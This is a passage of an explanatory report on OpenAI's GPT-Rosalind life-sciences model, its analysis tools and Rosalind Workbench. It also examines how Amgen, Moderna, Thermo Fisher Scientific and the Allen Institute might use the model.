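The scientist should open the sources here, because results from cultured cells, mice and patients can look similar in a one-line summary. A summary could also mislead by mixing cancer types, since these drugs, used alone, work less well in colorectal cancer than in lung cancer.

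Next, the scientist looks at the protein in three viewers that OpenAI added to Codex. The sequence viewer shows position 12. The alignment viewer places KRAS next to other RAS proteins to show whether they have the same amino acid at that position. The structure viewer shows the pocket with an inhibitor in it. The scientist can ask the model questions about whatever is on the screen.

A trained person can quickly spot some errors this way, such as a structure of the wrong protein. But a structure shows one molecule in one position, not whether the drug reaches the tumor or how long it keeps working.

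OpenAI says experts can review each step and file in the demonstration, which ends with options for follow-up. The written description does not list these options, but reasonable ones would be to confirm the mutation with a second test or to try a drug combination on cells that have become resistant. A team would still have to choose between them, considering cost and the samples it has left, and a doctor would need more than this analysis to choose a treatment.

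KRAS G12C is an easy case for a demonstration. It has approved drugs, many published structures and a large literature, so every database contains something useful. For a new target, most of these searches would return little, and the scientist would depend much more on the model's reasoning and on new experiments.

### Sequencing files and Rosalind Workbench

The tumor demonstration begins with processed records, but the sequencing plugin can also start with raw data. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user supplies a list of samples, reference files and FASTQ files, which contain the sequenced fragments and a quality score for each letter of the sequence. The goal is to measure bulk RNA, which indicates average gene activity across all the cells in a sample.

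The plugin first checks that the inputs are valid. It then uses established programs, Salmon to estimate the activity of each gene and MultiQC to gather the quality checks into one report. The input check can catch missing or badly formatted files, but if someone in the laboratory swapped the labels on two tubes, the files could look normal. A scientist who knows the samples might notice the swap if, for example, a male patient's sample shows gene activity found only in women's tissue.

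A second example uses single-cell RNA data, which measure each cell separately. The plugin removes poor-quality cells, labels the rest by type and draws a map that places similar cells near each other. It chooses the quality cutoffs from the data, using measures such as the number of active genes and the share of RNA from mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. A high mitochondrial share often means a cell was damaged. But heart muscle cells naturally have a high share, so a cutoff that works for blood could remove healthy heart cells.

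The plugin also warns the user if it lacks the software to find doublets, which are pairs of cells that the machine recorded as one. If doublets go undetected, two ordinary cells could look like one cell of a new type.

In both examples, the plugin records where each result came from and how the data was processed. If a gene stands out in the final chart, another scientist can trace it back through the filtering steps to the original files. The record also shows the cutoffs, so a colleague can rerun the analysis with different ones, though it doesn't prove that the original cutoffs were right.

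In August 2026, OpenAI brought these tools together in Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace in Codex and ChatGPT. It launched with customizable guided workflows for checking FASTQ files and analyzing bulk and single-cell RNA, and it has viewers for sequences, structures and other biological data. Scientists without Codex can download Workbench from its own page, while Codex users can open it there. Like the two plugins, it works without GPT-Rosalind.

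Workbench lets the scientist check the inputs, approve an analysis plan before it runs, follow the run, and look at the quality measures and saved files before moving on. Approving the plan is probably the most valuable check, because an expert can catch a flawed comparison, such as treated cells from one week against untreated cells from another, before anyone has spent time on the results. An inexperienced user may approve the plan anyway. OpenAI still describes Workbench as a research preview, although GPT-Rosalind left that stage in September.

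### Planning an experiment on a plate

A sequencing analysis can be finished on a computer, but testing a drug target requires wet-lab work. Much of this testing uses plastic plates with rows of small wells, each holding a separate reaction. The common 96-well plate has 8 rows and 12 columns.

Suppose a team wants to know which of ten compounds blocks its target. On a 96-well plate, it could test each compound at eight concentrations, which takes 80 wells, and use the other 16 for controls, such as wells with no compound or with a drug known to work. To turn a target into such a protocol, a model would have to choose the assay and the cells, set the concentrations, assign the wells, and calculate how much of each liquid to add to each well. A scientist would then check the controls, the arithmetic, and whether the laboratory has the materials.

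OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind can help review controls and troubleshoot protocols. However, OpenAI's listed examples for life scientists using Codex are all computational, and neither the launch announcement nor the June update describes a plate experiment from start to finish.

OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs an automated laboratory, is better documented. It used GPT-5, a general model, to try to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments for 384-well plates, Ginkgo's machines ran them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. The companies went through this cycle six times.

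The Decoder reported that a coding mistake in converting units left one plate with only two sugars, glucose and ribose, so it made no protein. A simple program could catch this error by checking that every well has all its ingredients. A well with the right ingredients at ten times the intended concentration would be harder to catch.

People still had to handle the reagents and improve the protocols. The project's main results also came from a single protein. When the researchers tried twelve others, a common laboratory method detected only six of them, so a recipe that works for one protein may need more work for another.

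Laboratory results are messier than those in published papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of everyday laboratory work. A scientist at the bench may remember that one row of wells dried out, or that the cells looked unhealthy that morning. GPT-Rosalind can take such details into account only if someone writes them down.

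### Connecting an organization's own data

Competitors can search the same public databases, so a drug company's advantage lies largely in its own results. In OpenAI's launch video, the model starts by reading the company's files on assay results, plans for measuring the drug's effect in patients, and the safety of each target. It also reads a target product profile, which describes the drug the company hopes to sell. It uses these files to give a first ranking of the three asthma targets before searching public sources.

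This order is convenient, but it could lead the model to look for support for its first answer. A careful team could run the public search separately and compare the two rankings.

Using a large company's internal data is harder than pointing Codex to a folder of files, because the results are spread across many systems, such as electronic laboratory notebooks and compound databases, often with different names for the same molecule. According to OpenAI, some workflows can use this internal knowledge, but the feature is "not fully available out of the box". What they can do depends on how the company has organized its data, and the company may have to write its own skills or automation. Someone who knows the data also has to explain it. A column called "activity" might hold a percentage in one project and a concentration in another, and a model that mixed them up could rank the compounds in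 the wrong order.

The organization then has to control who can use the model and what data it can reach. In an Enterprise workspace, the owner controls access to the model through a role for approved users. A person can have several roles, and a role that grants access overrides an "off" setting in another, so an owner who checks only one role could miss someone who has access.

These settings control the model, but access to the company's data needs separate rules. If GPT-Rosalind connects to a database through a shared account with broad rights, a scientist on one project could use it to find out about another project's secret compounds. Limiting the model to data the user is allowed to see is safer.

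Searches can also reveal what a company is working on. If a scientist asks the model to look up an unpublished target in a public database, the request goes to a computer outside the company. One search reveals little, but hundreds about the same protein could suggest the company's interest in it. Some organizations may therefore prefer to keep their own copies of the most important databases.

Finally, the team needs a record of what it ran. The sequencing plugin keeps one for its own analyses, but a decision about a target may combine several analyses with internal files and database searches. A full record would include the request, the files and their versions, the date of each search, the code, the model version, and the name of the person who approved the result. The dates matter because public databases change, and the same search may give a different answer a few months later.

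The model can also give different answers to the same question. Buntz asked Wang how this fits with regulated work, where companies must be able to reproduce a result. Wang answered that such models are good at producing workflows that give the same result each time, writing tests and inspecting the output. For example, GPT-Rosalind could write a program that converts assay data from one format to another. The team would test the program, then use it unchanged for every batch instead of asking the model to convert the data again.

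This does not solve the problem for judgments such as ranking targets, which no fixed program can make in the same way. A team can repeat the request several times to see whether the ranking changes, and avoid switching models halfway through a study. OpenAI lets organizations with access to GPT-6 Rosalind Research keep using the 5.5 version for their existing workflows.

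## What did Amgen and Moderna plan to do with it?

At the launch, Amgen and Moderna each issued a short statement from one executive about their interest in GPT-Rosalind. Moderna's chief executive said the company was already using the model, while Amgen's head of AI discussed only its potential. Neither executive named a research project, so the companies' existing research is the best guide to how they might use the model.

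### Amgen's statement

OpenAI's product page, *GPT-Rosalind*, includes a statement from Sean Bruich, Amgen's senior vice president of artificial intelligence and data. Bruich said that the life sciences demand precision at every step, and that the questions are complex, the data "highly unique" and the stakes high. He said Amgen's "unique collaboration" with OpenAI lets it apply OpenAI's most advanced tools in new ways, "with the potential to accelerate how we deliver medicines to patients".

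Bruich's statement commits Amgen to very little. He did not name GPT-Rosalind, and his words would apply equally well to ChatGPT or Codex. He didn't say which diseases or drug programs Amgen had in mind, how many scientists would have the model, or how the company would judge whether it helped. Delivering medicines faster could mean anything from choosing targets sooner to preparing regulatory applications faster. Only OpenAI's announcement connects Amgen's use to research and discovery.

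Bruich had been more specific about an earlier model. In August 2025, Amgen's scientists and technologists tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest general model. *Generative AI Tools Support Amgen's Mission to Serve Patients* (Amgen, 2025) quoted Bruich as saying that the company's internal evaluation had found notable improvements in accuracy and reliability, and that teams had also reported better output. Amgen published no scores and did not describe the tasks. In April, Bruich reported no such findings for GPT-Rosalind. Amgen may have had the model for too short a time or preferred to keep its findings private.

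Amgen was also an early customer for ChatGPT Enterprise. It gave staff access in phases so that it could test the software and fit it into their work before extending it to the whole company. It may well have introduced GPT-Rosalind the same way, especially since each user needed individual approval.

### Amgen's own AI research

Amgen specializes in biologics, drugs that consist of proteins or other large molecules and usually come from living cells. In his *Letter to Shareholders* of March 18, 2026, a month before the launch, chief executive Robert Bradway wrote that developing a biologic can take more than a decade and that Amgen wants AI to shorten this time and raise the odds of success. According to the letter, Amgen's AI systems help it find drug targets supported by genetic evidence, generate new proteins and predict how candidates will perform before they reach the laboratory.

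Bradway called the human genetic data behind these systems one of the world's richest collections. Much of it comes from deCODE genetics, an Icelandic company that Amgen bought in 2012. *Amgen CEO Bob Bradway is using AI to find drug candidates*, a secondhand account in The Executive Brief, reports that others in the industry doubted the purchase at the time and that Amgen now runs an NVIDIA supercomputer in Reykjavik.

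Genetic data can help identify a drug target because people differ from birth in how active their genes are. If people with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein might protect everyone else. But this evidence doesn't prove that a drug will work. In earlier trials, for example, Amgen's olpasiran substantially lowered lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that raises the risk of heart disease. A person's level of lipoprotein(a) depends largely on their genes. Amgen is now running a large phase 3 trial to find out whether lowering it prevents heart attacks and similar events, because a model can't determine that by reanalyzing the genetic evidence.

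For protein design, Amgen worked with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, to build a protein language model called AMPLIFY. It learns patterns in the order of amino acids, much as an ordinary language model learns patterns in the order of words. Scientists can use the amino acid patterns to help predict what a protein will do. According to Amgen's *Bio Meets Tech* (2025), better training data let the developers train AMPLIFY faster and with less computing power. Amgen released the model as open source, so other companies can use it.

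Amgen has also built a research platform for multispecific medicines, which can act on more than one target at once. For instance, one end of a molecule can attach to a tumor cell and the other to an immune cell, bringing the two together. These molecules are harder to design than ordinary antibodies because both ends have to work in the same molecule.

This early research competes with human trials for money. Amgen spent about $7.3 billion on research and development in 2025, including support for drugs already on the market. Bradway wrote that a growing share was going to later-stage clinical programs as more drugs advanced. GPT-Rosalind is mainly for early research, so even a large efficiency gain there would directly affect only part of the budget.

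Amgen has an unusual advantage in testing the model, because it sells drugs that act on the targets in two of OpenAI's demonstrations. Tezepelumab, the asthma drug that blocks TSLP, is Amgen's Tezspire, which it developed with AstraZeneca. Sotorasib, one of the two drugs for the KRAS G12C mutation, is Amgen's Lumakras. OpenAI has not said that Amgen helped with either demonstration, but Amgen's scientists know these targets well and have years of unpublished results to compare with the model's answers. They would notice, for example, if a summary of KRAS drugs in colorectal cancer left out the combination of Lumakras and Vectibix, which US regulators approved in 2025 for some patients whose earlier treatments had failed.

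### A possible use at Amgen: redesigning an antibody

Amgen has not said which tasks it gives GPT-Rosalind, so the example here is inferred from Amgen's descriptions of its research and the functions OpenAI lists for the model.

Amgen's *How AI and Life Sciences Research Are Revolutionizing Protein Drug Development* (2023) explains how the company combines AI design with automated laboratory testing. It also describes models made from human immune tissue, which could show early whether a protein drug is likely to provoke an unwanted immune response. Such a response can make a drug unsafe or cause the body to clear it before it works.

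Suppose an antibody binds well to its target but provokes a response in the tissue test. A scientist could ask GPT-Rosalind to synthesize the published evidence on similar antibodies and the reactions to them. The model might then generate the hypothesis that immune cells are recognizing a particular stretch of nine amino acids. The team could test this by changing the stretch.

Each of the nine amino acids can be replaced with any of 19 others, which gives 9 × 19 = 171 versions with one change. There are 36 pairs of positions, so there are 36 × 19 × 19 = 12,996 versions with two changes. An automated laboratory might test all 171, but it would need a way to narrow down the 12,996. In Codex, GPT-Rosalind could write a program that runs AMPLIFY on every version and keeps the most promising.

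Next, the model could help plan the experiment by proposing about 90 versions of the antibody to make, with the original as a control, and specifying in advance what result would count against the hypothesis. For instance, if all the versions provoked the same response as the original, the nine amino acids probably weren't the cause. Amgen's machines would then make and test the antibodies, and GPT-Rosalind could help analyze the results.

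AMPLIFY's ranking would only be a rough filter. A protein language model can estimate whether a sequence resembles those of working proteins, but only the laboratory tests would show whether a plausible version still binds to the target and no longer provokes the immune system.

It is also unclear how much GPT-Rosalind would add at Amgen, which already has protein engineers and its own software. The model would probably help most with the work between the specialized steps, such as reading papers, writing code and tracking why the team rejected each version. OpenAI's general GPT-6 models can now design proteins themselves, so Amgen might give more of this task to a general model than it could have in April.

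### Moderna's statement

Moderna develops medicines that use messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. Its COVID-19 vaccine gives cells instructions for making a protein from the virus, and the immune system learns to recognize that protein.

Stéphane Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, called GPT-Rosalind an important step in helping scientific teams reason across complex evidence, data and workflows. He said Moderna was "already seeing" how the model can synthesize complex data and turn the resulting insights into experimental workflows, which could speed up research and development. Iraola Iribarren quoted both statements in *What to know about OpenAI's new model for life sciences research GPT-Rosalind*, written for Euronews the day after the launch.

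Bancel said more than Bruich. He named the model, indicated that Moderna had seen it at work, and mentioned two functions. But his statement that it "can" do these things could rest on a week's trial by a few scientists, and faster research is still only a potential benefit. An experimental workflow might be a detailed protocol or a list of suggested next steps, and Bancel did not say whether anyone at Moderna had carried one out. Like Bruich, he named no research program and gave no number of users or measure of success.

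The two functions Bancel named closely match the evidence synthesis and experimental planning that OpenAI advertised in its announcement. Perhaps Moderna found these most useful, but a partner's statement for a product launch would probably mention them anyway. Bancel was already enthusiastic about OpenAI in 2024, when he said that Moderna believed "what OpenAI is doing is going to change the world", according to MobiHealthNews' *OpenAI expands partnership with Moderna for customizable GPTs*. His launch statement is good evidence that Moderna was trying the model in April 2026, but it only weakly indicates how much the model helped.

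### How Moderna already used ChatGPT

Moderna began working with OpenAI in early 2023. That year, it built an internal chatbot, mChat, on OpenAI's API in two weeks and launched it in May. By spring 2024, more than 80% of Moderna's workforce had adopted mChat, according to BioSpace's *Moderna Among Companies Partnering With OpenAI to Boost AI Efforts*.

Moderna then moved to ChatGPT Enterprise, which lets employees build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT given instructions and documents for a particular job. MobiHealthNews reported in 2024 that staff had made 750 of them within two months and that users averaged 120 conversations a week. Moderna's post *Collaboration with OpenAI*, from the same year, called AI a key part of the company's ability to grow, as it planned to launch several products within a few years.

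By December 31, 2024, Moderna had 4,500 monthly active users, 1,600 custom GPTs in use and about 1 million messages a month, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about 220 messages per user each month, or roughly 50 a week, well below the earlier average of 120 conversations a week, even though a conversation contains at least one message. The average may have fallen as more of the company joined because the first users were unusually keen, or Moderna may have counted differently. Either way, the early figure was a poor guide to use after a wider rollout. The same could happen with GPT-Rosalind, whose first users at each company are likely to be the scientists most interested in AI.

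These figures cover the whole company, including lawyers and sales staff, so they do not show how much Moderna's scientists used ChatGPT for research. An episode of the Feedforward Member Podcast about Moderna is more relevant because it describes AI tools that connect data from different therapeutic areas, so that scientists can learn from each other's experiments. For instance, a team working on a cancer treatment might find that a vaccine team had already tried a similar mRNA sequence and had trouble making it. The episode mentions GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so it describes Moderna no more than a year before GPT-Rosalind launched.

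Many Moderna staff already used OpenAI's software, so the company could start trying GPT-Rosalind quickly. For the same reason, it should compare GPT-Rosalind with what its scientists could already do in ChatGPT rather than with working by hand.

### Moderna's research

Moderna has to decide which protein a medicine should make and how to write the mRNA for it. Cells read mRNA three letters at a time, and most amino acids have several three-letter codes. The average is about three, so even a small protein of 100 amino acids can be encoded by around 3<sup>100</sup>, or 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, different mRNA sequences. Some of these last longer in the cell or produce more of the protein.

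Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of these sequences, so researchers use specialized software to choose among them. OpenAI tested the April model on predicting what RNA sequences do and writing new ones, in its evaluation with Dyno Therapeutics. Of the tests in OpenAI's announcement, this one is the closest to Moderna's work. However, OpenAI did not say what function the RNA had, and Dyno develops gene therapies, which may need different properties from a vaccine.

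Moderna also designs cancer treatments for individual patients. In *Designing drugs on a computer* (2024), from Moderna investor Baillie Gifford, Bancel explains how they work. Moderna compares DNA from the patient's healthy cells with DNA from the tumor to find the mutations. Its scientists then write an mRNA sequence that helps the immune system detect mutations it had been missing. Each treatment is for one person, whereas Moderna could make the same COVID-19 vaccine for a billion people.

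GPT-Rosalind is unlikely to be used to choose the mutations for each patient in a trial, because that requires a fixed procedure that treats every patient's data the same way. It might be more useful for studying results from many patients to see which kinds of mutation the immune system responded to. Moderna has not reported using it for either purpose.

Moderna had good reason to want faster research, with 41 programs in human trials at the end of 2024. In *Moderna 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Bancel (2026) wrote that the company had a difficult year in the United States and had concentrated on execution, scientific progress and financial discipline. It had three approved products by then, up from two a year earlier. A company in this position has to be selective about new projects, so a model that helps it drop weak ones early could be more useful than one that suggests many new ideas.

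### A possible use at Moderna: planning a combined vaccine

Moderna is known to have used OpenAI's software early on to draft target product profiles, which set out such things as who a planned medicine is for and how well it should work. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), drafting one usually takes clinical, product and marketing teams several weeks, and they sometimes have to go through as many as 300 pages of evidence.

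ChatGPT Enterprise helped Moderna's teams extract facts and assumptions from these documents, draft sections of the profile, and flag important details and possible errors. The teams still had to review the output. In December 2025, Moderna reported that one core step of the analysis had gone from weeks to hours in some cases. GPT-Rosalind launched four months later, so it played no part in that speedup.

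There is no public evidence that Moderna has used GPT-Rosalind for these profiles, but the task fits both functions that Bancel mentioned. For example, the profile for a combined flu and COVID-19 vaccine, a kind of product that Bancel discussed in the Baillie Gifford interview, might assume that each part works as well in the combination as it does alone. That assumption may not hold, because one part of a combined vaccine can weaken the immune response to the other.

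GPT-Rosalind could synthesize complex data by finding where the evidence documents make this assumption, then searching for results from earlier combined vaccines. It might report that some combinations worked well while others produced fewer antibodies against one of the viruses, and list the doses and age groups in each study.

To test that, the model could propose giving one group of animals the combination, another only the flu vaccine, another only the COVID-19 vaccine, and another an injection with no vaccine. The laboratory would measure antibodies against both viruses in every group. If the combination produced far fewer flu antibodies than the flu vaccine alone, the team would have to change the doses or lower its expectations in the profile. A scientist would still have to decide how large a difference matters, and whether animals are a good guide to older adults, who often respond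 less strongly to vaccines.

For much of the rest of the profile, GPT-Rosalind would be little better than ordinary ChatGPT. Estimating how many people would choose one injection over two, for example, takes no special knowledge of biochemistry. Marketing staff also might not be on Moderna's list of approved users. The scientists could check the biological assumptions with GPT-Rosalind and pass their conclusions to colleagues who use the general model.

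### What has come out since April

OpenAI has published little more about either company's use of the model. When it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June, it described some new abilities that could suit Amgen, such as predicting how changes to a small molecule affect its potency and toxicity. Amgen's Lumakras is a small-molecule drug. But OpenAI quoted Novo Nordisk as the customer in that update and added nothing from Amgen or Moderna.

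Bruich's April statement is still on OpenAI's product page, now alongside results from tests that OpenAI introduced in June. A reader could easily take the statement as praise for those results, but Bruich made it before OpenAI released the newer model.

Amgen has continued to discuss AI publicly, including in *How AI Is Changing Drug Discovery* (July 9, 2026). Neither OpenAI's June update nor its product page identifies a target, molecule or experiment that came from Amgen's or Moderna's use of GPT-Rosalind.

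## What did Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute plan to do with it?

Thermo Fisher Scientific appears to have published no plan for GPT-Rosalind. The Allen Institute's chief technology officer commented briefly at the launch on using the model to find and align data. Both organizations mainly supply other researchers, whereas Amgen and Moderna develop medicines. Thermo Fisher sells instruments, chemicals and research services, and the Allen Institute publishes large datasets that anyone can use.

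Both organizations have said much more about other AI projects. Thermo Fisher announced a broad agreement with OpenAI six months before the launch, and the Allen Institute has a partnership with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

### What Thermo Fisher sells

Thermo Fisher sells most of what a laboratory needs for an experiment, including instruments and reagents (the chemicals and biological materials that an experiment uses up). It also works under contract for drug companies. Its Patheon business manufactures drugs for them, and its PPD business, a contract research organization, runs their clinical trials. PPD helped run the phase 3 trial of the COVID-19 vaccine from Moderna, another early-access partner.

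Thermo Fisher's revenue rose 6% from a year earlier to $11.01 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Thermo Fisher sees higher Q1 earnings amid strong biopharma demand*. Thermo Fisher had just completed its $9 billion purchase of Clario, which handles clinical trial data.

If a drug fails in phase 3, the drug company loses most of what it spent developing it, but a contractor like Thermo Fisher still gets paid for running the trial. So Thermo Fisher benefits from AI mainly if AI helps it do the same work faster or more cheaply, or offer a service that wins customers from competitors.

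### The October 2025 agreement with OpenAI

On October 16, 2025, Thermo Fisher (2025) announced that it was building OpenAI's models into its product development, services, dealings with customers and internal operations. It would do this through OpenAI's API, and it listed four plans:

- use the models in PPD, one of the first areas of focus, to shorten clinical trials
- help customers identify sooner which therapies are unlikely to succeed, so they can move their money to better ones
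- add AI to Accelerator Drug Development, a package of services that runs from early development through trials to manufacturing and sale
- give its own employees ChatGPT Enterprise

The company didn't say which steps of a trial the models would speed up. Trials require a lot of paperwork, such as protocols, consent forms and safety reports, and a general language model could draft much of it. It could do less to speed up recruiting patients and seeing how they respond.

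Thermo Fisher could lose some business under the second plan. A drug that a customer drops early won't need a phase 3 trial, which PPD might have run, or large-scale manufacturing, which Patheon might have done. Thermo Fisher may expect customers to spend the savings on other projects and hire it for those. The trade publication R&D World described Accelerator as a suite of contract manufacturing and research services, so a customer that keeps using it would pay Thermo Fisher at each stage.

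Thermo Fisher's plan to give employees ChatGPT Enterprise may have mattered most for GPT-Rosalind. The company had already announced that plan and has its headquarters in Massachusetts, so it would easily have met OpenAI's April requirements on account type and location.

Otherwise, the agreement is a poor guide to what Thermo Fisher would do with GPT-Rosalind, because most of it concerns later stages of drug development. *Thermo Fisher and OpenAI collaborate to accelerate drug development through AI integration* (Somers, 2025), an article for the company's website, described the aim as embedding AI "across its clinical trials business". The closest overlap with early-stage discovery is in spotting weak therapies, since finding that a drug's target has little to do with the disease gives scientists good reason to expect the drug to fail.

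OpenAI is also only one of Thermo Fisher's AI suppliers. According to Thermo Fisher's *AI ecosystem*, the company will build NVIDIA's technology into its scientific instruments and laboratory software. Another company, TetraScience, will convert data from different technologies into a standard form that AI can analyze. If a new Thermo Fisher microscope can interpret its own images, that feature may not use OpenAI's technology.

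### Using GPT-Rosalind and selling it

Thermo Fisher could use GPT-Rosalind in its own research or build it into its products. The October agreement covers both uses for OpenAI's other models, but OpenAI's current rules allow customers to use the GPT-Rosalind API only for internal research tools. OpenAI may have given its first customers different terms, and the details of Thermo Fisher's contract are not public.

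Product development would fit the current rules. For example, a Thermo Fisher scientist could use GPT-Rosalind to improve a kit for molecular cloning, in which researchers insert a piece of DNA into another so that cells will copy it. The model could help choose the enzymes and explain why some test reactions failed. The finished kit would contain enzymes and instructions but no AI model. OpenAI reported at the launch that the April model's most notable gain over GPT-5.4 on one set of laboratory tasks was in designing DNA and enzyme reagents for cloning. Thermo Fisher sells such reagents under its Invitrogen brand, though neither company has linked them to that result.

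A support assistant that let customers ask GPT-Rosalind about their own cloning problems would break the current rules. Thermo Fisher could build one with a general OpenAI model instead, but that model might refuse to answer some questions.

Contract research is harder to classify. A Thermo Fisher scientist might use GPT-Rosalind to analyze a customer's samples and send back a report. This might count as internal research because the customer would never use the model, but the customer would be paying for analysis done with it. OpenAI's public pages do not address this case. Since OpenAI approves each organization for a stated purpose, how this use is classified probably depends on what Thermo Fisher put in its application.

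The customer might object too. Competing drug companies can hire the same contractor, and each expects it to keep their data separate. Before using GPT-Rosalind on a customer's unpublished target, Thermo Fisher would have to check whether its contract with that customer allowed it to send the data to OpenAI.

Kimberly Powell, who leads healthcare and life sciences at NVIDIA, another supplier of research technology, said at the launch that combining this kind of reasoning with accelerated computing could "compress years of traditional R&D" into immediate insights. *OpenAI debuts GPT-Rosalind, a new limited access model for life sciences*, which appears to be a repost of a VentureBeat article, includes comments from her, Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, but none from Thermo Fisher. Powell's remark supports The Decoder's report that NVIDIA was a customer or partner, but it sounds more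 like a prediction about NVIDIA's customers than a description of its own project.

### The Allen Institute and its data

Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and his sister Jody Allen founded the Allen Institute in 2003. It is separate from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), another Seattle nonprofit that Paul Allen founded, which develops AI models. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Andy Hickl, the Allen Institute's chief technology officer, also played a key role in founding Ai2, according to the Milken Institute's speaker profile *Andrew Hickl*.

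The Allen Institute studies the brain, the immune system and how cells work, and shares its data, tools and models openly. Its best-known collections, some of them made with other institutions, include these:

| Collection | What it contains | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cell atlas | Gene activity in individual cells from the whole brain | 4 million cells in 5,322 groups |
| MICrONS | A wiring map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex | 200,000 cells and 500 million connections |
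| Human Immune Health Atlas | Gene activity in individual immune cells from healthy people | 1.8 million cells from 108 people |
| Cell image collection | 3D images of living human stem cells | 200,000 cells |

At the launch, Hickl said GPT-Rosalind stood out for making manual steps, such as finding and aligning data, more "consistent and repeatable in an agentic workflow". In an agentic workflow, a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. Unlike Amgen's Sean Bruich, Hickl named a specific kind of work, but he didn't say which of the Institute's datasets the model would work on. The VentureBeat repost quotes only those few words from him.

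Hickl also emphasized consistency, whereas Bruich and Moderna's Stéphane Bancel both talked about speed. His emphasis makes sense because many other scientists use the Allen Institute's data. If the institute mislabels a group of cells, laboratories around the world may repeat the mistake.

### Identifying cell types from gene activity

The brain contains thousands of cell types, and many look alike under a microscope. Scientists can tell them apart by which genes are active, which they measure by counting the RNA from each gene in each cell. For 4 million cells and 20,000 genes, that produces a table with 80 billion entries, most of them zero.

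After removing damaged cells, scientists adjust the counts, because the machine captures more RNA from some cells than others. Software then groups cells with similar gene activity. The scientists look for marker genes, which are much more active in one group than in the rest. A group with high activity of the gene *Gad1*, for example, probably consists of neurons that inhibit other neurons. Before naming the groups, the scientists compare them with earlier atlases and check where the cells are in the brain.

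The Life Sciences Research plugin and its companion for sequencing data already connect OpenAI's models to standard tools for this work, so GPT-Rosalind would not need to replace the grouping software. The model could save more effort in preparing the data, which is probably what Hickl meant by finding and aligning it.

Suppose a laboratory has data on mice with a condition like Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that release dopamine. To find out which cells the mice have lost, it wants to compare its data with the Allen Institute's atlas. One dataset might list genes by name and the other by identification number. One might label the brain region "midbrain" and the other "substantia nigra", which is part of the midbrain. The mice might also differ in age. Somebody has to find these differences and decide how to handle them, and two people might make different choices. A model that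 followed the same written procedure each time and recorded its choices would make the comparison easier to repeat.

A consistent procedure can still give the wrong answer. For example, a model might label every neuron with high *Th* activity as a dopamine neuron, because neurons need that gene to make dopamine. But neurons that release noradrenaline, another signaling chemical, use *Th* too. A scientist can tell the two apart by checking for *Dbh*, a gene that is active in noradrenaline neurons.

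A harder problem is that a sick dopamine neuron may reduce its *Th* activity before it dies. The model's results might then suggest that half the dopamine neurons are gone when many of those are still alive, and a drug that could save them would look useless. To check whether the neurons are still there, the scientists could look for other marker genes or count the neurons in slices of brain tissue.

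### The Institute's more detailed plans with Anthropic

In February 2026, two months before GPT-Rosalind came out, the Allen Institute announced a partnership with Anthropic to develop AI agents for its research. The Institute's *Partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research to help cure disease* lists four jobs for the agents: collecting and categorizing descriptions of brain data, analyzing petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of mixed data, designing DNA, and classifying brain cells by function, shape and other properties. The Institute says the first job could take human scientists months.

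Anthropic (2026) described specialized agents that would work together. For instance, one might combine different kinds of omics data, another might model changes over time, and a third might design experiments. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), the Allen Institute's Grace Huynh said the goal was to use AI for specific parts of research, such as data analysis, rather than everywhere. Many of the researchers already used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

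These plans are for Anthropic's Claude models, so they don't show what the Institute would use GPT-Rosalind for. But the first job overlaps with the data preparation that Hickl mentioned in April. The Institute may have been comparing the two companies' models on the same work, or different teams may have preferred different models.

The Institute also develops its own AI models. Allen Institute's *Bloom* introduces one that needs much less data than usual and is meant to speed up research and help find targets for gene therapies. In a newer program, the Institute is working with the University of Washington and Fred Hutch Cancer Center to build open models and datasets for biological design, according to Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*.

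The Allen Institute can publish its data and results, but scientists elsewhere need OpenAI's approval to repeat any step that used GPT-Rosalind. The Institute could make its analyses easier to repeat by having the model write ordinary code, then checking that code and publishing it with the data. Others could then run the same analysis without the model.

In June, the Institute moved closer to drug development by launching Brain Health, a program with $400 million in commitments over 14 years (Rice, 2026, *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*). That averages about $29 million a year, or 0.4% of what Amgen spent on research and development in 2025. The program will work on genetic medicines, starting with treatments for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, Huntington's, ALS and Lewy body dementia. These medicines use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, so researchers need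 to know exactly which types of cell to reach. The Institute's atlases could help them identify those cells. The Institute has not said whether Brain Health will use GPT-Rosalind.

### What OpenAI could gain from each partner

Anthropic has said that the Allen Institute gives it detailed feedback from everyday scientific work, including on failures that don't appear in more controlled settings. OpenAI wrote in April that it would work closely with leading scientific institutions to evaluate GPT-Rosalind's real-world impact, but it didn't say what each partner would contribute.

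OpenAI needs help from working scientists. Joy Jiao told Buntz in June that outside experts had written the grading criteria for the company's biology tests and that a separate group of experts had checked them. Yunyun Wang said OpenAI had based its test of laboratory troubleshooting on changes scientists had made to their protocols. Neither said whether any of these people or protocols came from the early-access partners.

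The Allen Institute could be an especially useful tester because it can check some answers quickly. It could give the model 10,000 brain cells that its experts have already classified and compare the model's answers with theirs the same day. Amgen, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether the model chose a good target. The Institute would have to use unpublished data, since OpenAI may have trained the model on the public atlases.

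For the same reason, OpenAI wouldn't need a partnership to get the Institute's published data, which anyone can download under each dataset's license. The Institute's staff could offer information that is harder to get, such as why they rejected a label or which samples they don't trust.

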